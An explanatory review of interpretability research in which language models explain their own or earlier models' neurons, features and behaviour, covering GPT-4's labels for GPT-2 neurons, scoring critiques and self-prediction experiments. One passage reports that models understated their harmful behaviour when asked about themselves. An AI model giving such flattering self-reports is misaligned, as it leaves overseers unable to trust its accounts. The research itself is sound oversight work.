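# Using language models to interpret their own earlier checkpoints and smaller predecessors

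## What is being compared when a model explains itself or a predecessor

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network follows, and nobody can read those rules directly from the billions of numbers inside it. Interpretability research tries to work out what such networks have learned and why they answer as they do. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for part of this work. One model, the *explainer model*, describes in plain words what some part of another model, the *target model*, responds to, how the target model will answer a question, or why it gave the answer it did.

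The explainer may be unrelated to the target, a later version of it, or the target itself. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* raises the possibility that people could use a model as the interface to its own internals, so that a doctor whose diagnostic model predicts acid reflux could ask it what led to the prediction. The drawback of self-explanation is that the account comes from the system under examination, and the newest model has no successor to ask instead. If models explained their predecessors well and themselves badly, the people who oversee the newest model would always have the worst explanations for the model they most need to understand. Testing for this gap takes care because several different comparisons have similar names.

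### One sentence on its way through a model

Take the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of". A language model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information between tokens, so that "of" receives something from "Paris", and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each token separately and often supplies stored facts. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this total after layer ℓ in a form that comes to

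h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [attention(k) + MLP(k)], summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) is the list that the token started with. The value of h at one layer for one token is an *activation*. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, every activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer the model converts the activation at "of" into a probability for each possible next token, and "France" comes out on top.

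A single number in that list rarely means anything on its own, probably because models pack more concepts into an activation than it has numbers. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that each tend to represent one recognisable thing. To measure how strongly a feature is present, they multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give the example of a direction that is active on Tokyo, NYC and Paris, which could be described as "city names". The usual tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features chosen from a large set. For Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features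 for each layer.

Training changes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples and produces a later checkpoint. A *predecessor* is an earlier checkpoint or an earlier released version in the same line. For example, Llama 3 8B is a predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. A *sibling* belongs to the same family and generation but has a different size, so Llama 3.1 70B is a sibling of Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions of a model may both answer "France" but compute somewhat different activations in producing that answer.

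### Explaining behaviour and explaining internals

Some questions about the Paris sentence concern behaviour, such as which word the model will produce or whether a misleading hint in the prompt would change the answer. Barez and colleagues define the behavioural approach as studying a model through pairs of inputs and outputs, treating everything in between as a black box. Anyone who can run the target model can check a behavioural explanation about the hint by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

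An explainer can be asked what the activation at "Paris" encodes, or what it contributes to the answer. An explainer's prediction about the contribution can be checked by activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces the activation with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of" and sees whether "France" changes to "Italy". A description of what the activation encodes, such as "city names", can't be tested as directly. Li and colleagues graded descriptions against automatically generated labels, which were often bad. When 100 descriptions graded zero were checked by hand, only about 27% were attributed to errors by the explainer, and 43.5% to faults in the labels.

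A model's behaviour can mean a single reply or a tendency across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) distinguishes a property of one reply, such as its second word, from a rate, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the activations in the run that produces a reply already hold information about that reply, while a rate exists only as the general policy in the weights and is not represented in any single run. They have not tested this by looking inside a model. If this is right, introspection would help a model predict its next reply but would do little for its knowledge of its own habits.

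Which model should explain best also depends on whether the task is to predict behaviour or describe activations. An explainer can predict much of a target's behaviour without any access to it, using only general knowledge of how AI assistants tend to act. To describe an activation, it has to interpret a list of numbers in the target's own format, which gives a close relative of the target an advantage.

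### Measuring the gap

Let q(E,T) be the quality of explainer E's account of target T, on whatever scale an experiment uses, such as the share of correct forecasts, a grade for a description, or a correlation. Let N be the newer model, O the older one, and X another model.

| Measure | Definition | Meaning of a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor gap | q(N,O) − q(N,N) | The newer model explains the older one better than it explains itself |
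| Successor advantage | q(N,O) − q(O,O) | The newer model explains the older one better than the older one explains itself |
| Privileged access | q(T,T) − q(X,T) | A model explains itself better than another explainer does from the same evidence |

"Privileged access" is a term from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which people notice in themselves without watching their own behaviour. The condition about evidence matters because a model can be right about itself without privileged access. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that makes its output more or less random. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that when other researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. It was judging by the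 style of the sentence, as any reader could. The standard test, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it, trains the target and a second model on identical data about the target and compares their forecasts.

A real advantage on this test would still not be introspection in a demanding sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model labeling the sentiment of a sentence also reads out its own hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. They would want evidence that the model represents its own states *as* states. An overseer who only needs accurate explanations doesn't have to settle this question, since q measures accuracy regardless of how the explainer achieves it.

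When T is the older model O and X is the newer model N, the older model's privileged access is q(O,O) − q(N,O), which is the successor advantage with its sign reversed. Both measures keep the target fixed and change the explainer.

The predecessor gap keeps the explainer fixed and changes the target, and that makes it treacherous. Suppose N scores 80 on O and 60 on itself. This looks like blindness to oneself. But perhaps O is a small model with simple features that any explainer would find easy. If an unrelated model X scores 75 on O and 55 on N, the whole 20 points come from the targets. The remedy is to subtract the gap that X shows:

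[q(N,O) − q(N,N)] − [q(X,O) − q(X,N)]

With these invented numbers the corrected gap is 20 − 20 = 0.

To see what the subtraction removes, assume that a score is a sum of three parts: the explainer's general skill s(E), the ease of the target e(T), and a term m(E,T) for anything special to the pair. Then

- predecessor gap = e(O) − e(N) + m(N,O) − m(N,N)
- successor advantage = s(N) − s(O) + m(N,O) − m(O,O)
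- privileged access = s(T) − s(X) + m(T,T) − m(X,T)

Differences in how easy the targets are distort the raw predecessor gap, and differences in skill between explainers distort the other two measures. A self-explainer that beats a *stronger* outsider is therefore especially good evidence of privileged access, because the difference in skill favors the outsider. The corrected gap cancels both skill and ease, leaving only the pair terms, but its accuracy depends on the choice of X. A sibling of O, for instance, may have its own affinity with O, which the subtraction would wrongly count against N, so using several different outsiders is safer than using one. The calculation also breaks down near the top of a scale, where an explainer that scores 98 on an easy target has no room to show that it could do better.

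Published scores suggest how much target difficulty can matter. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features, and it scored 76.2 out of 100. Fine-tuned to describe the features of Google's Gemma 2 9B, it scored 34.45. Gemma is not a predecessor of Llama, but the same arithmetic applies. To estimate the effect of target difficulty, one can use the paper's baseline, a simple lookup that finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its description. It scored 58.5 on Llama and 32.4 on Gemma, a difference of about 26 points with no explainer model involved. Subtracting this from the roughly 42 points between the two Llama scores leaves about 16 that could reflect Llama's special relation to itself.

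Blandfort and Pawar use *noise ceilings* to address a related problem. A measured rate of behaviour contains sampling error, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would not correlate with it perfectly. They estimate the highest correlation attainable for each target and report scores as a fraction of it. This corrects for noise, but not for a target whose behaviour is consistent but still hard to predict. In another part of the study, they had each of six models read the behavioural records of all six, including its own, which fills every cell of the explainer-by-target grid. The corrected gap requires a complete grid of at least four cells, and experiments on successive versions of one model rarely include one.

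### Which "self" the experiments test

Prompting an off-the-shelf model to describe its own activations tends to give poor results, so experimenters usually fine-tune a copy of it for the job. Li and colleagues train only the explainer and leave the target unchanged, so the two no longer have the same weights. They say that they therefore use "self-explaining" loosely, since in the strict sense the same weights would have to produce both the behaviour and the explanation. In the notation above, their q(T,T) is really q(T′,T), where T′ is a later checkpoint explaining the frozen model it came from. Self-explanation in the loose sense is therefore a small case of a newer model explaining its immediate predecessor.

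If people want to understand the activations of T, the looser sense causes few problems, because T stays available and unchanged. It causes more when a model describes its own behaviour, because training it to do so can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own past answers to questions. They tracked each model's bias towards answering "yes", meaning how much more often it affirmed a given behaviour when the affirmative answer was "yes" than when it was "no". The training that taught the models about this bias also changed it, by 0.269 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.051 in Gemma 4 31B, so the tuned Llama was partly describing the model it had been before. Training again on fresh records may change the behaviour again. The description matches the model only at a fixed point, where another round of training would leave the behaviour unchanged.

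*Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) reports a similar effect in much simpler networks. Classifiers trained to predict their own internal states alongside their ordinary task became simpler and easier to predict, with a narrower spread of weights. The effect grew as the training put more emphasis on self-prediction.

### Three possible causes

The simplest cause of a gap would be capability. A newer model usually knows more and reasons better, so it may write better explanations of anything, including its predecessor. This raises s(N) and so produces a successor advantage. It cannot produce a corrected predecessor gap, because N uses the same skill to explain O as to explain itself. N may well be harder to explain because it has more in it, but that is a property of N as a target and would affect every explainer.

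Another possible cause is how similar the two models' activations are. Li and colleagues found that explainers whose activations were more like the target's generally described its features better, and that a much larger model from the same family explained the target less well than the target explained itself. If similarity is the cause, a model should be its own best explainer, followed closely by its nearest relatives, and the corrected predecessor gap should be negative. Which model is older would not matter, so the handicap would be about the same when O reads N as when N reads O. How quickly the handicap grows as models become more distantly related depends on whether separately trained models learn similar representations. Barez and colleagues judge the evidence for recurring features and algorithms to be better than the evidence for shared representations, where recent studies have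 found the measured similarities to be fragile.

The remaining possibility is that self-description has limits of its own, and only this would produce a positive corrected gap that passes to each new model in turn. The limits might come from training, which shapes how models talk about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated harmful behaviour when asked about "you" rather than about AI agents in general. Changing the question or the training might fix that. A more radical view is that the limit is logical.

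### Can a system hold a complete model of itself?

The informal argument is a regress. A complete model of a system, kept inside that system, would have to include the model, and the model's model, and so on. There are also formal versions, mostly from the foundations of physics. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses a diagonal argument of the kind by which Cantor proved that the real numbers outrun any list. Number all the measurements a system can make on itself, and let g(a,b) be the outcome in row a and column b of a table. Now define a new property by going down the diagonal and changing every outcome:

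u(m) = δ(g(m,m)), where δ(p) is never equal to p.

No measurement in the table can capture u, because the outcome of such a measurement at its own place on the diagonal would have to differ from itself. The function δ represents the assumption that a system cannot measure itself without disturbing what it measures. A simple equivalent is to ask a model to predict whether its next answer will be yes or no, and then to give the other answer. If it follows the instruction, any prediction it makes will be wrong.

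Other results support the same conclusion. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) uses a diagonal argument to show that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, even when every question about that state has a definite yes-or-no answer. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* shows that adding a monitoring component to a system does not give it a complete representation of the whole.

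The other half of Svozil's paper presents a contrasting result. For any system capable of universal computation, the recursion theorem guarantees a program that outputs its own full description whatever its input. The system can therefore contain a complete description of the program's code, but the theorem does not cover the changing state of the machine that runs it. Nor does having the description make it possible to predict the program's behavior in general, because no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will eventually do. For a language model, the full description is the file of weights, and having that file does not explain how the model works.

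The better reply is that an explainer doesn't need to give a complete model. The label "city names" replaces thousands of numbers, across a great many contexts, with two words, and it is useful because it leaves out nearly everything. The explainer also doesn't have to describe the run it is in. The experimenter records an activation from the target, then gives the recording to the explainer in a separate run, even if both runs use the same weights. Reading the recording does not alter it, so the disturbance that δ represents never occurs.

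The argument is also weak as an account of a predecessor gap, because it applies to every system that models itself, GPT-2 as much as the newest model, and gives no estimate of how much accuracy is lost. Using a larger outside model would not remove the limit either, because somebody would then have to explain the larger model. A more modest conclusion of *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, that a system cannot in general test its own self-model, does carry over to language models. A self-explanation has to be tested from outside, for instance by rerunning the frozen target without the hint or by swapping the activation that the explanation describes.

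## GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023, OpenAI published the first large test of using one language model to explain another's internals. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then two months old, to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had released in 2019. A *neuron* is a single unit inside one of a model's MLP modules. It computes one number for each token, and it *fires* on a token when that number is high. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. People had labelled neurons by hand before, but that was far too slow for a model of this size, let alone for the much larger ones that OpenAI hoped to inspect eventually.

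GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came between the two models, so GPT-4 was reading a small and distant predecessor.

### Explain, simulate and score

The researchers first ran 60,000 excerpts from GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts in which it fired most strongly on any one token. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list with a number beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short phrase about what makes the neuron fire. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the fifth layer, for which the phrase was about citations.

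To test the phrase, the researchers gave it to GPT-4 again in a separate run, together with excerpts that had played no part in writing it. In this role GPT-4 was the *simulator*. It saw the label and the text but none of GPT-2's numbers, and it had to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real values:

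r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²],

where a is the real value at a token, s is the simulated value, and ā and s̄ are their averages.

Suppose an invented neuron fires on capital cities, and GPT-4 has labelled it "city names". The simulator then reads a sentence of ten tokens:

| | The | train | from | Paris | to | Rome | passes | near | Milan | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
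| Real value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The real values average 2 and the simulated ones 3. Paris and Rome each contribute 8 × 7 = 56 to the numerator. Milan, where the label leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, contributes −2 × 7 = −14, and the seven remaining tokens contribute −2 × −3 = 6 each. The total is 140. The sums of squares are 160 and 210, so r = 140 / √33,600, or about 0.76. If the simulator had predicted 5 for each city instead of 10, the score would be the same, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The score would be 1 if the train had passed near water instead of Milan, even though the label would be just as wrong.

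OpenAI's researchers also had a more demanding score. While GPT-2 processed a text, they overwrote the neuron's real values with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2's next-token probabilities moved. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated values) / D(average value).

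Here D is the average shift in the probabilities, and the denominator is the shift caused by fixing the neuron at its average value. A label scores 1 if the simulated values leave GPT-2's output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average value. This score took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the labels with high scores, in case GPT-4 had been writing phrases that only it could decode.

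### Most labels scored badly

The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. Scores fell in the later layers. OpenAI's public summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and another group later counted about 1,700 in the released data. By either count, fewer than 0.6% of the labels scored that high. OpenAI described most of these well-explained neurons as "not very interesting".

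OpenAI also had contractors write explanations. These scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, so GPT-4's weakness at explaining can't fully account for the low scores. Some neurons probably have no short description, and the simulator may have failed to use good explanations. GPT-4's labels were also often too broad, like "city names" in the invented example. Scores rose when GPT-4 was asked to propose possible counterexamples and then revise the label based on the neuron's activations when GPT-2 was run on them.

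### A stronger explainer helped a little, a larger target hurt a lot

Bills and colleagues repeated the procedure with explainers of different strengths and found that scores rose with the explainer's capability, a rise Atkinson and Feucht described as slow. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers, using a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator throughout. On randomly chosen neurons, GPT-3.5's labels averaged 0.096 and GPT-4's 0.121. When they replaced the prompt's list of tokens and numbers with plain text, followed by the words on which the neuron fired most, the averages were 0.125 for GPT-3.5 and 0.124 for GPT-4. The samples of neurons differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but human ratings fit the same pattern. Raters who did not know which prompt had produced a label gave GPT-3.5's labels 3.49 out of 5 and GPT-4's 4.37 with the original prompt, and 4.31 and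 4.40 with the simpler one. Much of GPT-4's lead seems to have come from handling the original prompt's awkward format better.

The target's size had a much larger effect, and Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the target grows. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain, and larger models have more of them.

These two trends are the study's main contribution to the question of predecessors, but they are easy to overinterpret. In the notation of the previous section, GPT-4 is N and GPT-2 XL is O, and the study measured q(N,O). It did not measure how well GPT-4 explains its own neurons, q(N,N), so the predecessor gap cannot be calculated. If the target trend continued up to GPT-4's size, GPT-4 would explain its own neurons less well than GPT-2's, and the raw gap would be positive. But that gap would only reflect that GPT-2's neurons are easier to explain,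 and the contractors would presumably show it too.

There is no score for GPT-2 XL explaining its own neurons, and this procedure could hardly have produced one. The original prompt averages 2,338 tokens, by Lee and colleagues' count, and GPT-2 can read only 1,024 at a time. GPT-4's advantage over its predecessor was therefore that it could do the task at all.

Being related to GPT-2 could hardly have helped GPT-4 explain its neurons, because GPT-4 saw the activations only as numbers written beside words, much as a person would. An unrelated model of equal skill should do about as well, and a model labelling its own neurons this way would have no advantage over an outsider. The study is therefore evidence about the explainer's skill and how easy the neurons are to explain, but almost no evidence about privileged access.

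OpenAI expected explanations to improve as models became more capable, but that is enough only if the explainer's skill grows faster than the target's difficulty, and on the 2023 trends it did not. Part of the difficulty came from choosing neurons as the thing to explain. OpenAI also searched for directions in GPT-2's activation space that were easier to explain. It started with a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, used an optimiser to adjust the direction to fit the simulation, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This comparison overstates the method's success, because the optimiser was moving each direction towards its label. But it shows that a large model could contain things GPT-4 was able to describe, even where GPT-4 could not explain the neurons well.

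### What a high score can hide

The most thorough criticism came within months, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Huang, Geiger and colleagues took 300 neurons with the method's best labels, those scoring 0.8 or more. For each label they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit it, put the words into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. It did so 64% of the time. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron did fire, and only 50% of these fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday in one test sentence but not on Thursday in another. Within this top group, a label's original score did not predict its accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

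The reason is the same as in the Milan example. The original test used ten excerpts, five on which the neuron fired strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is false, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, also criticizes simulation scoring because it rewards labels that cover everything a neuron fires on but seldom lowers the score of labels that cover too much.

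A label can also predict perfectly where a neuron fires without explaining what the firing does, as OpenAI acknowledged from the start. For example, "full stops" would be a correct label for a neuron that fires on full stops, but the neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect GPT-2 XL's output as GPT-4's labels suggest. They used activation patching, which swaps neuron values between runs. If the neurons labelled as year neurons really carry the year, giving them their values from "The year after 2000 is" while GPT-2 XL processes "The year after 2023 is" should change its answer from 2024 to 2001. In most tasks of this kind, swapping the neurons picked out by GPT-4's labels had no more effect than swapping neurons picked at random, though neurons for numbers were an exception. Neurons picked by measuring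 which ones responded to the relevant words did far better. The labels therefore missed groups of neurons that were effective when swapped together, so the poor results can't be explained by concepts being spread over too many neurons for changing a single one to matter.

Neurons also often respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. One neuron may fire on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Five top excerpts may show only one of these, and a short explanation has little room for the others. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several cooperating agents address this by splitting a neuron's behaviour into clusters and labelling each one. They split one neuron's behaviour into a cluster about causation and another about the use of prepositions.

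GPT-4 both wrote the labels and simulated the neurons to score them, so a low score may mean a bad label or a bad simulation. In OpenAI's tests, larger simulators did better, but none did as well as people. Vague wording in the labels makes simulation harder. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the labels contain the similarly vague phrase "related to".

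Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how high a score one could get without a label. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 everywhere else averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 had no information about which excerpts were the top ones, so it could not have applied this rule, but the result means that a score of 0.16 is no evidence of skill at picking out the right tokens. The labels do contain some information, since Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.197 when Chen gave it the right labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones.

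Chen does not show that published rankings are wrong, and the two trends from 2023 are effectively rankings. The trend across explainers is more reliable than the trend across target models, because a comparison of explainers can use the same neurons and excerpts, so whatever inflates one score inflates the other. Comparing target models, as any measurement of a predecessor gap by this method does, changes the neurons and excerpts along with the model, so the inflation may differ between scores.

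### From labels to agents

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, but the method is still in use. In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and had Claude 3 Opus label them. Chen lists this work among those that adopted the explain-and-simulate approach. Features tend to mix fewer meanings than neurons do, which removes one obstacle to explaining them, but published feature labels turned out to contain many errors. Opus was larger than Sonnet but belonged to the same generation. The useful comparison would be to have Sonnet label its own features from the same excerpts. Since the explainer receives the excerpts as text, there is little reason to expect the two models' labels to differ except through general skill.

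Later that year the research lab Transluce fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write neuron descriptions and used it on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI had needed its best model for this job, but Transluce did it with a small one. The explainer and target came from the same original weights, but this was hardly introspection, because the explainer's input was excerpts with the important words marked, not activations.

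Researchers have also let explainers run experiments. An early example is MAIA, a 2024 system described by Atkinson and Feucht, in which a version of GPT-4 investigated image models. It could generate or edit a picture, see whether a neuron responded, and use the result to choose the next picture. This addresses the weakness that Huang and colleagues exposed, since an agent that thinks a neuron responds to days of the week can test it on "Thursday". Explainers also now use more kinds of evidence. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reports on work by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra interpreted and modified a model's raw weights, typed out as text. Some of Anthropic's auditing agents can now use natural language autoencoders.

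Giving the explaining model more freedom has not reliably produced better explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain *circuits*, groups of components that together carry out a task. One such task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuits came from Pythia-160M, LLaMA-7B and two sizes of GPT-2, all old models unrelated to Claude. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls. GPT-5 then judged whether the result matched what human experts had published on the same circuit.

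The agent did fairly well, but so did Claude Opus 4.1 when the researchers gave it a fixed set of experimental results and asked it to answer in a single pass. Some of the mismatches came from the experts' errors. One published account describes an attention head in Pythia as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, that token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

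A bigger problem was that Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to have memorised the published findings for at least one of the tasks, and could guess others from superficial cues. Memorisation could bias any comparison between a model and its predecessors. Interpretability researchers have studied GPT-2 for years, and their papers are in the training data of every recent model. Nobody has published comparable papers about a model that is still in training. A new model may therefore explain an old one better than it explains itself just because it was trained on papers about the old one, which would make the predecessor gap positive without any difference in insight. The corrected gap should remove most of this advantage if the outside explainer was trained on the same papers. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not need the experts' answers. If two components have the same function, as the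 agent's descriptions imply, a researcher should be able to swap one for the other inside the target.

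## Models predicting their own behaviour, tested against other models

GPT-4 received GPT-2's neuron activations as numbers written beside words, so any relation between the two models could not help it. Being related is more likely to help when the task is to predict behaviour, because a model predicting its own answer can use the same internal processes that would produce that answer, and an unrelated model can't. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test of this idea that most later work has copied or criticised. It defines a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if the model reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and the same question, does not.

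### Questions about an answer the model has not given

Binder and colleagues asked models hypothetical questions about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their output would be if they received the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". If a model would complete that prompt with "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". They asked about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical and complete the sentence. Other questions were whether the next number in a sequence would be even, whether the model would pick the option that brings in more money, and whether its choice in a multiple-choice test would be one of two named options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. To grade the reply, the researchers ran the prompt on its own in a separate conversation and compared the model's output with its prediction.

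Off-the-shelf models refused about half of these questions, and overall they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained on six kinds of prompt and tested on six others. For example, a model might be trained to predict the second letter of the next country in a list, then tested on a list of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

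Any model trained on records of GPT-4o's behaviour would learn something about GPT-4o. To find out how much, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the same number and mix of examples from GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples from Llama.

| Explainer | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was the stronger model, but it trailed Llama by 16.7 points on Llama's own behaviour. Because the table fills all four cells of an explainer-by-target grid, differences in skill and in the ease of the targets cancel when one adds the two models' privileged access:

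(48.5 − 31.8) + (49.4 − 36.6) = 29.5 points.

Nearly 15 points per model therefore depend on which model is explaining which. The set-up slightly favoured the outsider. Self-prediction training shifts a model's behaviour a little, and the researchers tested predictions of the shifted behaviour. They gave the outsider records of that behaviour, while the self-explainer had learned from records made before the shift. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

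GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples. Models trained to predict themselves also learned information that was missing from their training data, which gave only the single most likely answer to each question. For example, when asked to name an animal, a model might answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so the second letter would be "a" 70% of the time. On questions like this, self-prediction training cut the average error in Llama's stated probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. Llama showed no clear advantage of this kind on ethical choices or multiple-choice questions.

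The study also includes a real predecessor, GPT-4. When GPT-4o was trained on GPT-4's records, its accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4%. With GPT-4o as N and GPT-4 as O, the successor advantage is 36.2 − 49.6 = −13.4 points and the raw predecessor gap is 36.2 − 49.4 = −13.2. The newer model therefore predicted itself much better than it predicted the older one, whereas a model blind to itself would show the opposite pattern. GPT-4o also predicted GPT-4 barely better than it predicted Llama, so being from the same product line hardly helped. That may only be because GPT-4o was a freshly trained network with little in common with GPT-4 beyond the name. The raw gap doesn't correct for one model being easier to predict than the other, but their nearly equal scores on themselves give no sign of a large difference.

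### Where self-prediction failed

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In a single pass through the network, some layers would work out "Fuji" and later layers would pick out its second letter. The researchers did not examine a model's internals to check this, but the explanation fits the models' failures. A model can't compose a whole film review in one pass, and models could not beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer when the property depended on a long text, such as the sentiment of a review, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply.

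On another task, Llama predicted its own behaviour better than the baseline, but no better than GPT-4o trained on Llama's records. The task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" The self-trained Llama was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o and 50% for the baseline. Giving way to a doubtful user is a habit, and training on records of a habit seems to help another model predict it as much as it helps the model that has it.

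The training also did not improve self-knowledge in general. On a broad test of situational awareness (what a model knows about itself and its circumstances), the GPT-4o trained to predict itself scored 0.48, while a control version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. Binder and colleagues concede that the skill currently has no practical use, since anyone can find out what a model would say by running it.

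### After the model's behaviour changes

In their experiment most relevant to successive versions, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour and checked whether its self-predictions changed to match. They took the GPT-4o checkpoint that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts, such as naming the next country in a list. None of these examples contained a hypothetical question, so the new checkpoint received no information about how its own behaviour had changed. It also began to answer many other prompts differently, including prompts outside the training set.

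The researchers asked the new checkpoint the hypothetical questions about held-out prompts on which the answer had changed between checkpoints. Its predictions matched its own current behaviour 35.4% of the time and the earlier checkpoint's 21.7% of the time. The result was similar for GPT-4 and weak for GPT-3.5.

So when the model correctly described either version of itself, it was mostly the current version. At least 43% of its predictions matched neither. This is surprising if models predict their own behaviour by recalling training data, because every record of "its own" behaviour that the model had trained on came from before the change. Self-simulation easily explains the result. If the same weights complete the list of countries and answer the hypothetical question about it, a change in the first will tend to carry over into the second.

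Fine-tuning may instead have made the model's answers more uniform and so easier to guess. To check this, Binder and colleagues rebalanced the test prompts so that guessing the most common answer would work equally well for both checkpoints, and the model's predictions still favoured its present behaviour. However, they did not test whether a second model, trained on the old records and shown the same 1,000 answers from Claude, could infer the shift. They thought it unlikely that another model would shift in the same way, which is plausible but untested.

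The 21.7% measures only how often the new checkpoint's account of itself happened to match its earlier version. It is not a score for explaining a predecessor, because nobody asked the new checkpoint what the earlier version would have said. Measuring a predecessor gap would require asking each checkpoint about both, naming the version in the question, and training an outside model on the same records.

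Models also began to lose the ability to predict their own behaviour at all when trained on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers, although early trials suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would prevent this. Successive commercial versions of a model usually differ by far more than 1,000 training examples.

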